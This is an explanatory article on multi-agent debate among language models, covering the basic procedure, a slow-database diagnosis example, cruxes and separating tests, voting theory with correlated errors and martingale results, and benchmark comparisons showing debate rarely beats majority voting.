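# Cross-Examination Between AI Agents: Does Exchanging Answers Expose Weak Assumptions or Only Produce Agreement?

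## What an exchange between agents is meant to do

In cross-examination between AI agents, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, and then revise or defend their own. An agent here is one running instance of a language model with its own context, which is the text available to the model as it writes. The agents may all be copies of one model. Copies can still answer differently because a model chooses its words partly at random, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different conclusion.

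Agents that disagree have often approached the question differently, using different assumptions or steps. Researchers hope that an exchange will show which approach rests on a weak assumption and which check could decide between them. The worry is that the agents will come to agree without finding either.

### The basic procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the procedure to a student solving a school geometry problem in two ways. To find the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the student can notice the right angle and take half of 3 × 4, or estimate an angle with the law of cosines and work from there. The student becomes more confident if the results match, but has to "cross-examine the reasoning and assumptions of each line of work" if they differ.

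The version for language models, which most papers call multi-agent debate and which goes by peer debate here, runs as follows.

1. In the blind round, every agent receives the question and answers it without seeing the others' work.
2. A program copies the agents' answers, usually with their reasoning, into one another's prompts.
3. Each agent reads the other answers and writes a new one, which may simply repeat the old.
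4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, with all agents revising at the same time.
5. The program takes the most common final answer as the group's answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, express this mathematically. An agent's answer in round t is a function of the question and the answers it saw from round t − 1, and a voting function turns the last round's answers into a single answer. With zero rounds of debate, the result is a majority vote on the blind round. That vote is therefore the natural baseline, and debate does not reliably beat it.

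Du and colleagues illustrate the steps with a puzzle about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the blind round, Agent 2 calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as an unknown, subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, settles on 40 rubies by trial and error, and answers 225. After reading Agent 2's solution, Agent 1 accepts the 140 rubies but still subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. One round later it also answers 595. In its last message, Agent 1 endorses Agent 2's figures without mentioning the emeralds, so a reader cannot tell whether it found its mistake or deferred to Agent 2.

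Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. They report cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. A vote cannot do this because it can only select an answer that an agent has already given. But they also found the agents "agreeable", perhaps because of how models are trained on human feedback. A prompt that presented the other answers as "additional advice" led to longer debates and better final answers than one that asked for a response "based off the opinion of other agents".

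Despite the triangle comparison, these steps don't require agents to question each other. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as "closer to answer sharing than targeted deliberation". Every agent receives the same pool of answers, and no agent is assigned to find the faulty step in a particular one.

### An example: the slow database

Suppose the order search in an online shop used to take a fraction of a second and now takes several seconds. Two agents read the same logs. Agent A blames a missing index. An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table. Agent B blames lock contention. While a program changes a row, the database locks it so that no other program can use the half-changed row, and a search that needs the row may have to wait.

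| | Agent A: missing index | Agent B: lock contention |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The search filters on a column without an index; the database therefore reads the whole table; the reading accounts for most of the delay | Other programs write to the table during the search; their locks conflict with it; the waiting accounts for most of the delay |
| Weakest assumption | That the reading accounts for the delay. The index may have been missing for years while the search was fast | That the locks conflict with the search. Many databases let a search read the old version of a row and carry on |
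| Expected result if concurrent writes stop | The search stays slow | The search becomes fast |
| Expected processor time | Close to the total time | Far below the total time |

Agent A can prove that the index is missing, and Agent B can prove that the shop writes to the table all day. These proofs don't settle the disagreement, because each agent can accept the other's fact and keep its own conclusion. They need a separating test, a check whose expected result is different under each explanation. For example, they could stop the writes for a few minutes and run the search again to see whether it is still slow.

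A less disruptive test compares a query's total time with its processor time, both of which the database already records. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot slow-running queries in SQL Server* divides slow queries into those that are running and those that are waiting. A query that takes 3,000 milliseconds and uses the processor for 2,900 of them is running, usually because it reads a lot of data, and a missing index is a common cause. A query that takes 2,000 milliseconds and uses the processor for 300 has spent about 1,700 waiting. Locks, slow disks and scarce memory can all make a query wait, so Agent B would still have to look up the type of wait. Microsoft adds that one query can do some of both. The shop may have both a missing index and a locking problem, in which case it would be useful to know which adds more delay.

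The example is close to systems that people have built. *LLM As DBA* (2023), a paper on language models as database administrators, lists missing indexes and lock contention among the root causes of slow queries. In a follow-up system, *D-Bot* (2023), several agents with different specialist knowledge diagnose a fault, advise one another on mistakes and unclear results, and then revise their diagnoses, calling diagnostic tools again if they need more evidence. On one group of test faults, the full system found the root causes 77% of the time, against 39% for a version with a single agent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review step, because the full system also had more specialists looking for causes. An agent in *D-Bot* can also take new measurements after reading another agent's objection, whereas an agent in the basic procedure has only the text of the other answers.

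### Cruxes and separating tests

One use of these exchanges is to choose between routes. This use has no settled name, and "route discrimination" is not an established term. The closest terms in the literature are "crux" and "discriminating test" (also called a "separating test").

The term "crux" comes from a technique for human disagreements, in which two people look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that would change each one's mind about the first. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique to language models and defines a crux as a sub-question on which separate runs of a model disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. One example is a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program. The agent has decided, without saying so, that those inputs don't matter, and the code's reviewer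 needs to know that. In the database case, the crux is whether the search spends its time reading or waiting.

Models seem to be poor at listing the cruxes before forecasts are written. Reber and colleagues asked models to predict the points on which forecasts would differ for 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then compared these lists with the points on which finished forecasts did differ, and found less overlap than random shuffling of the two lists would produce. For one game, a model proposed free-throw shooting as a point of dispute, but one of the actual disputes was about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Models did better after reading a single finished forecast, but still missed many cruxes.

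A blind round is useful because agents that read each other's answers from the start may never produce disagreements to examine. The number of agents also matters. Two forecasts of a basketball game yielded about 4 distinct cruxes and nine yielded 28, with no sign of levelling off, although on the Metaculus questions the count settled at around five. This evidence all comes from forecasting, and a technical diagnosis with only a few possible causes may have fewer hidden disputes.

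Once the agents find the crux, someone still has to turn it into a test with a definite result. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the cruxes models name by how much they move a prediction market, includes two similar-sounding cruxes about the theft of jewels from the Louvre. One was whether suspects would be arrested, and the arrests shifted the market by 0.135 bits, a measure of how far the odds moved. The other was whether suspects would be formally charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken in the news, and shifted the market by 0.002 bits. The question "Does the slowness persist?" likewise needs more exact wording, because stopping the writes also frees the processor and the disk, which could speed up the search a little on either route. The agents should agree in advance on how large a drop in search time would count for Agent B.

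### Better answers or better supervision

Two lines of research are called debate, and they have different purposes. One, peer debate, aims at better answers. Du and colleagues proposed it in May 2023, inspired by *The Society of Mind*, a book that describes intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts. In the same month, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that once a model working alone is confident of an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea. Their example is a puzzle about how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. A model that reviewed its own work stayed with three revolutions, while a second agent, instructed to disagree, pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a fourth.

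Judged debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly, a problem now known as scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two agents argue against each other before a human judge, hoping that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the idea grew out of Christiano's work on splitting hard questions into easier ones, and language models were then too weak to test it.

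The two designs treat a change of mind in opposite ways. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient counter to Alaska. They concede that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. In peer debate, the purpose is for agents to revise bad answers. Both kinds of debate can have a judge. Liang and colleagues use a language model to end the debate and pick out the answer, but their goal is a better answer, not supervision.

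### Why agreement is ambiguous

Suppose three agents look at the slow database. After the blind round, two blame the missing index and one blames locks. After the exchange, all three blame the index. The third agent may have noticed in the others' reasoning that the processor was busy throughout and corrected itself, or it may have copied the majority. It may also have changed its answer because the program asked a second time, since an agent that finds both causes about equally likely can name either one on any given run. The final answers are the same in all three cases.

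Whether a change of answer helps depends on the true cause. If the true cause is locking, an agent that switches from the index to locks makes a wrong-to-right change, and the reverse is a right-to-wrong change. If the true cause is something else, such as outdated statistics that lead the database to plan its searches badly, switching from locks to the index is a wrong-to-wrong change, which leaves accuracy unchanged but can still bring the group closer to agreement. Copying can produce any of the three, including a wrong-to-right change when the majority happens to be right, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that an agent followed the argument.

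To measure how much the other agents contributed, an experimenter needs a no-peer control, in which agents answer again without seeing anyone else's answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this control with five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice exam questions. They kept only the questions on which the five had disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then reconsidered its first answer under three conditions: alone, with the other agents' answers in view, and with their answers and reasoning in view. Answers changed in 37.0%, 46.9% and 50.6% of the pairs respectively. The full exchange therefore raised the rate of change by 13.6 percentage points over reconsidering alone. Without the control, an observer might have credited the exchange with all 50.6%.

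Agents working alone also made all three kinds of change. Of their 1,923 changes, 727 were from wrong to right, 452 from right to wrong and 744 from one wrong answer to another. A group can therefore improve between the first round and the last even if its members learn nothing from each other.

The control has to match the exchange in everything except the peers' answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Hao and colleagues found that agents changed 8.8% of their answers when the prompt told them to answer again and 16.7% when it told them to reconsider. Using "reconsider" in the debate prompt and "answer again" in the control prompt would therefore make the peers look more influential than they were. The control also has to use the same model as the exchange, because the rate of change without peers on the exam questions ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.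 The blind round only prevents the agents from communicating. Copies of one model have learned from the same text and can make the same mistake separately, so unanimity in the first round is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated experts.

Agents can also agree on an answer for different reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but whose explanations of how it works all contradict one another. Something similar could happen with the database. Agent A might want to add an index so that the search reads less. Agent B might want the same index because, without one to find its rows, a write can lock many more of them, and for longer. Their answers would match, but stopping the writes would still distinguish their explanations.

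## Theory: what reading another agent's answer can add

A group of agents can be right more often than its individual members by voting, without exchanging answers, so the theoretical question is what reading each other's answers adds to a vote. Most of the theory builds on a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each member of a group is right with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If it is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member, and a larger group does worse.

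If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 0.346, exactly four with probability 0.259, and all five with probability 0.078. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. With 101 such agents, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time.

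### Correlated errors

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which breaks Condorcet's independence condition. Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for agents that are always wrong together. The effective number of independent votes among N agents is then

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging N independent votes divides the variance by N, whereas averaging correlated votes divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives. Five agents with r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/r as N grows. At r = 0.5, a thousand agents are worth just under two independent votes.

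In *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI systems reach their conclusions, Chang and Chang (2026) credit the result to a 1992 paper by Krishna Ladha and recommend reporting the effective number instead of the headcount. They also warn that a single average correlation is an approximation. It doesn't determine the majority's accuracy, which depends on how the errors coincide. For example, suppose the five agents give one shared answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half. The correlation is 0.5 and the majority is right 64% of the time. Other patterns with the same correlation give different accuracies.

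### If agents only count answers

The best-known argument that exchange adds nothing to a vote comes from Choi and colleagues, who model agents that revise their beliefs by counting. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. To answer a question, it draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities, and uses them to pick an answer. Overall, its chance of picking an answer equals that answer's share of the tallies. An agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, written (3, 2), is right with probability 0.6. After reading a round of answers, the agent adds one to the matching tally for each.

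Suppose this agent reads the answers of four peers, each of which is also right 60% of the time.

| Peers that are right | Probability | New tallies | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | (3, 6) | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.154 | (4, 5) | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.346 | (5, 4) | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.346 | (6, 3) | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.130 | (7, 2) | 0.78 |

The agent's belief changes in every row, but the average of the new beliefs, weighted by probability, is still 0.6. A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The agent expects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 right answers from its peers, and (3 + 2.4) / (5 + 4) = 0.6. A sequence is called a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the agents it reads hold, on average, the same belief as its own. They conclude that "majority vote does essentially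 all the work".

The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles at a level that varies between runs, but its average over many runs is the starting share.

The theorem concerns individual beliefs, and a group's vote can get worse even when those beliefs stay the same on average. Suppose five identical agents start at (3, 2) and each counts all five answers, including its own, as Choi and colleagues assume. A vote on the blind round is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have added the same counts to their tallies. This makes them more likely to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, and the vote's accuracy falls to 66.7%.

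Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a vote. Let K be the number of possible answers and Δ the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and its closest rival. If the number of agents N is greater than K/Δ², the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The bound approaches 1 as N grows, even if the right answer has a probability far below one half, provided that no other answer is more likely. This extends Condorcet's result to questions with many options, but the bound is weak for groups of realistic size. For two answers with a 60/40 split, it applies only above 50 agents, and at 101 agents it guarantees only a 16% chance that the majority is right, when the true chance is about 98%. A second bound, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), works for any number of agents that are each right with probability p above one half. For five agents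 at 60%, it guarantees about 10%, against a true 68%.

### Where the martingale fails

The condition about average beliefs holds for identical agents that all read one another, for agents that read only their own earlier answers, and for separate groups of identical agents. It can fail if agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line. The middle one reads both neighbours, and the outer ones read only the middle. All start with tallies of (1, 1), and only the first answers correctly. After one round their beliefs in the right answer are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief no longer matches the average of the three, so the theorem doesn't cover the next round, but that doesn't mean the exchange will help.

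Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by tracking the mean accuracy of five agents over five rounds. In many cases accuracy barely changed, as with Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed near 80% on professional medicine. But the same model's accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, and Llama3.1-8B's rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first and second rounds. Chance may explain part of these changes, because the formal logic test had only 126 questions and the arithmetic test only 100, but the martingale is at best an approximation of how these models behave.

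A more basic limitation is that an agent in the model learns only how often agents like itself give each answer, and doesn't consider whether those answers are evidence. If an agent instead starts with a belief of 0.6, knows that each of its four peers is independently right 60% of the time, and updates accordingly, its belief in the right answer rises on average to about 0.66. If it then chooses the answer with more support, it is right 68% of the time, the same as a majority vote of five. Bare answers from equally good, independent agents can therefore be useful, but a program can get the same information by counting votes, without an exchange. To do better than the vote, agents have to learn something from the reasoning that comes with the answers, or from new evidence.

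*Debate or Vote* models closed questions and suggests that measures of similarity could replace the counts for open-ended ones. According to *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the theorem doesn't carry over to creative writing, which has no finite list of answers to count and varies continuously in quality. Where the theorem doesn't apply, an exchange may raise or lower the quality.

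### If agents weigh arguments

The effect of the exchange depends on whether agents can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose right answers come with more convincing explanations, so a reader adds two to its tally for every right answer and one for every wrong one. For the agent with belief (3, 2) and four peers, the expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.67. If the explanations for wrong answers are twice as convincing instead, it falls to 0.52.

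Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this ability to the counting model. After reading its peers, an agent also forms a "private critique", which adds a fixed amount to the tallies, divided among the answers according to its own judgment. Under the same condition as before, the expected change in its belief in the right answer is

δ / (S + m + wn),

where S is the sum of the agent's tallies, m the amount that the critique adds, n the number of answers the agent reads, and w the weight it gives each of them. The numerator δ is the expected amount that the critique adds to the right answer, minus the amount it would add if it merely repeated the agent's present belief. If the critique adds one point and gives 0.8 of it to the right answer, the agent with belief (3, 2) and four peers gains (0.8 − 0.6) / (5 + 1 + 4) = 0.02. The same critical ability is worth only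 0.2/15, or about 0.013, in the next round, because the tallies have grown.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the agents also read increasingly similar text as the rounds go on. Their errors become more correlated, which lowers the effective number of votes. Together, these effects would explain why accuracy in experiments often rises for a round or two and then levels off or declines. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the critique directly, by showing a model two of its own conflicting solutions and rewarding it for a correct final answer.

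In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that discussion helps an agent only if the evidence the agent draws from it favours the right answer more strongly than its existing belief does. Evidence that gives 55% of its weight to the right answer helps an agent whose belief in that answer is 0.5 but harms one whose belief is 0.6. For an outvoted right answer to win, its advantage in evidence must exceed its disadvantage in votes and prior belief. If four agents blame the missing index and one blames locks, and nothing else favours either, the case for locks must count for more than three votes. These weights help explain an agent's behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues don't suggest that a model stores them.

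An exchange can change the result of a vote in three ways. It can recover a right answer that was outvoted, produce a right answer that no agent had given, or replace the vote's right answer with a wrong one. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right on 68.3% of questions, the right answer is present but outvoted on 30.7%, and no agent has it on 1.0%. An exchange that recovers a fifth of the outvoted right answers gains 6.1 percentage points. If it also replaces a tenth of the vote's right answers with wrong ones, it loses 6.8 points and does 0.7 points worse than the vote. Correlated errors make a net gain harder, because they leave fewer outvoted right answers to recover.

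Real models seem to differ in whether they meet the condition. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing over a vote, as the martingale predicts, whereas the newer Qwen3-4B kept a gain over several rounds. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

An agent might also use its peers' confidence as a sign of how good their arguments are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are right more often. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state their confidence more accurately and to use each other's stated confidence. If the training fails, the extra weight can go to wrong answers and lower the expected belief in the right one.

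Zhu and colleagues' other proposal changes which answers the agents start with, not how they update them. It samples ten answers and begins the exchange with the five that differ most. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B. Their proof that this helps assumes that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success. That may not hold on easy questions, because selecting for variety discards repeats of the right answer that would have won a vote.

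Agents may also know different things. If one agent has the processor times for the slow database and another has the list of locks, each agent's answer can contain facts the other lacks. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, models judged debate and finds that its advantage over a single-agent method disappears if the debaters learned from identical data.

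### One right answer among the first

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate is more accurate than a majority vote, which seems to contradict the martingale theorem. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the two results as "complementary (and seemingly opposing)". The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the agents.

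In Hu and colleagues' model, an agent infers a "latent concept", meaning an interpretation of the task, before answering. For the slow database, one concept might be "the search reads too much" and another "the search is waiting". The agent updates its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule, based on how likely the task and the other agents' responses would be if that concept were true. The theorem requires that the task is most likely under the true concept for every agent, that responses are independent given the concept, and that at least one response in the blind round fits the true concept better than any other concept.

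These conditions exclude much of the problem, because if every agent finds that the logs fit the true cause best, no agent has a misconception about the logs. Responses also stop being independent when agents copy or refer to one another, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem most plausibly applies to a group in which one agent has found a convincing argument that the others can recognise.

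Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, use nearly the same model to study what happens without such favourable conditions. They show that an agent starts from the probability it would have given a response working alone, then weights each concept by the product of the likelihoods, under that concept, of all the responses it has read. Repetition therefore has a large effect. Suppose the question favours the lock explanation by 20 to 1, and each response blaming the index is twice as likely under the index explanation as under the lock explanation. Five such responses multiply the odds of the index explanation by 2⁵ = 32, which is enough to outweigh the evidence in the question. The agent treats every response as new evidence, even if all five come from copies of one model.

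Estornell and Liu prove three consequences:

- If all agents are identical, the probability that a round changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero as their number grows.
- If more and more responses share a concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next response, and the other responses and the question itself lose their influence.
- If some agents share a misconception, expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as their number rises. A misconception here means that a wrong concept seems to fit more than half of the relevant tasks better than the true one.

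The first two results are limits for very large groups, so they describe a tendency for the usual three or five agents. The third applies to small groups too. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding more models would solve the problem, because different models learn from much of the same text and are likely to share the misconception.

### Agreement without truth

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior beliefs and then receive different information, their estimates of a probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two such people will agree after a finite number of steps if they take turns announcing their estimates and revising them.

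Neither result requires the shared estimate to be accurate, or even to use everything the two people know. Suppose each person sees one of two fair coin tosses and estimates the probability that the tosses match. Whatever they see, each estimates 50%. They announce their estimates and agree at once, even though together they know the answer. If each had reported their toss instead, they would have settled the question. Agents that exchange only their conclusions can lose information in the same way.

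In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, which doesn't require rational updating, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's previous opinions, with weights that reflect how much they trust one another. Suppose three agents put the probability of a missing index at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If they trust everyone equally, they all arrive at 0.6 after one round. If everyone gives the first agent half of the weight and the others a quarter each, they arrive at 0.675. Repeated averaging leads to agreement under fairly mild conditions on who listens to whom, but the calculation doesn't take into account the true cause of the slowness.

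Language models satisfy Aumann's conditions only loosely, and Chang and Chang describe applying his theorem to them as an assumption. They argue that copies of one model come close to sharing a prior, so agreement between them is almost uninformative unless new evidence accompanied it. They propose measuring how much of the total change in belief happened in turns that introduced new evidence.

### A test compared with another opinion

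Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the value of different kinds of evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In the slow database example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.6 to the missing index and 0.4 to lock contention. It can stop the writes and check whether the search stays slow, which happens with probability 0.9 if the missing index is the cause and 0.2 if lock contention is. The second figure isn't zero because an unfinished change might still hold its lock. The agent can instead ask a peer. Because the peer is a similar model with similar tendencies, it answers "index" with probability 0.60 if the missing index is the cause and 0.55 if lock contention is.

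| | Stop the writes | Ask a peer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if the result favours the index | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 0.60 / 0.55 ≈ 1.09 |
| Belief in the index after that result | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Belief in the index after the opposite result | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Chance that the agent then names the true cause | 86% | 60% |

The last row shows the practical difference between the test and the peer's opinion. Without either, the agent would blame the index and be right 60% of the time. The test can reverse that choice, which raises the agent's accuracy to 86%. The agent still favours the index after hearing "locks" from its peer, so the opinion doesn't improve its accuracy. It would take 18 such opinions, all independent and all for the index, to move the agent as far as one test in which the search stayed slow, and copies of one model don't supply that many independent opinions.

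The peer's opinion is weak evidence mainly because the peer gives nearly the same answer whether the index or locks are to blame; its overall accuracy matters less. If a peer said "index" with probability 0.6 when the index was to blame and 0.4 when locks were, its answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and move the belief to 0.69.

A peer's message can also contain a test result. If it quotes a log entry showing that the search spent most of its time waiting, the reader should take that measurement into account, allowing for the chance that the peer misread or invented it. The reader can usually check the log. But a long explanation of how missing indexes slow down searches has a likelihood ratio close to one, because a model could write it equally well whatever the real cause was.

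## Comparisons with simple voting

Researchers compare debate with voting in two ways. They can take one vote before the agents read each other's answers and another afterward, which shows whether the same agents do better after the exchange. Or they can compare debate with a vote among more agents that uses the same amount of computation. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so this comparison needs a vote among at least nine agents. Debate sometimes beats a vote among three agents, but it usually ties with or loses to a vote among nine.

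### Early gains and doubts

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 significant gains over a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). Those models are now several generations old, and a single agent is a weaker baseline than a vote. In 2024, Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably outperform other ways of combining several answers, in tests that focused on medical questions.

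Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five published debate methods, including Du and colleagues' original, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, using four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. In 34 of 45 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single agent that answered directly, consistent with the early results.

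Most of this advantage disappeared when the single agent was told "Let's think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting). Across all models and benchmarks, each debate method was significantly better than this agent in at most 14% of cases. Du and colleagues' method was significantly worse in 42% of cases.

Voting among several step-by-step answers, which most papers call self-consistency, did better still. With GPT-4o-mini, it had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, it scored 82.1%, against 74.7% for Du and colleagues' method. But the best debate method scored higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH (75.9% against 74.0%) and on the AGIEval exam questions (68.9% against 67.1%).

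The MMLU gap probably overstates the harm done by exchanging answers. Zhang and colleagues told the voting agents to think step by step, but Du and colleagues' debate prompt had no such instruction, and debate did better when it was added. Debate's clearest win was on a programming benchmark, where AgentVerse scored 85.6% and a single step-by-step agent scored 78.1%. But AgentVerse also ran the programs and showed the agents the results, and this new evidence, rather than the exchange of opinions, could explain its higher score.

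### The same five agents before and after an exchange

To measure the effect of the exchange itself, Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the blind round with votes by the same number of agents after two, three and five rounds of debate. They tried three arrangements: every agent reads all the others' answers, every agent reads only some of them, or a central agent combines the answers. Their main tests used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, small models from 2024 with about seven and eight billion parameters.

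With Qwen, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best of the nine debate variants and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama, the averages were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Most of the improvement over a single agent was therefore available without agents exchanging answers. The table shows accuracy for voting and for the debate variant with the highest average, which ran for two rounds with both models.

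| Benchmark | Qwen, voting | Qwen, debate | Llama, voting | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Professional medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 75.7% |
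| HH-RLHF (which reply people preferred) | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.7% |

Debate's deficit with Qwen comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. These differences are small. On formal logic, debate's advantage is two questions out of 126. The best debate variant for each benchmark beats voting on five of seven with Qwen and two of seven with Llama. But this comparison favours debate, because a user would have to choose a variant before seeing the scores.

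Voting can be hard to beat on arithmetic because wrong sums often differ from one another, so two matching right answers can be enough to win. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, while a vote among five was right 99%. When every agent read all the others' answers, debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three, both worse than the single agent.

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller tests with other agents and tasks. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate variant scored 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. Giving the smaller Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist helped debate on professional medicine, where its best variant scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. With a different set of roles on GSM8K, voting scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. Agents can't simply vote on written summaries, so the researchers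 compared the best agent in each round instead. Its word overlap with a reference summary hardly changed from round to round.

### Rules that favour right answers

Debate should do better if agents are more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with an "oracle" version of debate, which locks an agent's answer as soon as it is right. Locking answers raised accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68% after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers. The oracle version beat voting on every benchmark except arithmetic.

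Only someone who already knows the right answer can use this rule. It also gives each agent several attempts and keeps the first right one, which would raise accuracy even if the agents never communicated. The result is therefore an upper limit on what debate could achieve if right answers were always recognised, and it does not show that the agents can recognise them.

Two other rules use the majority answer instead of the true one, so a user could apply either. Under the "conformist" rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the "follower" rule, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting that majority answer. After two rounds, both rules raised the average for debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% for a vote with no exchange. Both rules pull the agents back towards the majority, so much of the accuracy they recover may be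 accuracy the vote already had.

### Teams of different models

Different models make different mistakes, so a mixed team is more likely to produce at least one right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by choosing at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B each time an agent wrote a response. Du and colleagues' method then averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% for Llama alone. Most of the gain came from questions that only one of the two models could solve. But AgentVerse did worse with the mixture, averaging 74.0% compared with 75.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

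These results don't show whether the mixed team needed to exchange answers, because the main comparison doesn't include a vote among the same mix of models. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 teams of three different open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. They let each team debate for three rounds and compared the result with a vote among nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and debate scored higher in only 83 of 320 comparisons. A vote can apparently use most of the models' different strengths without an exchange.

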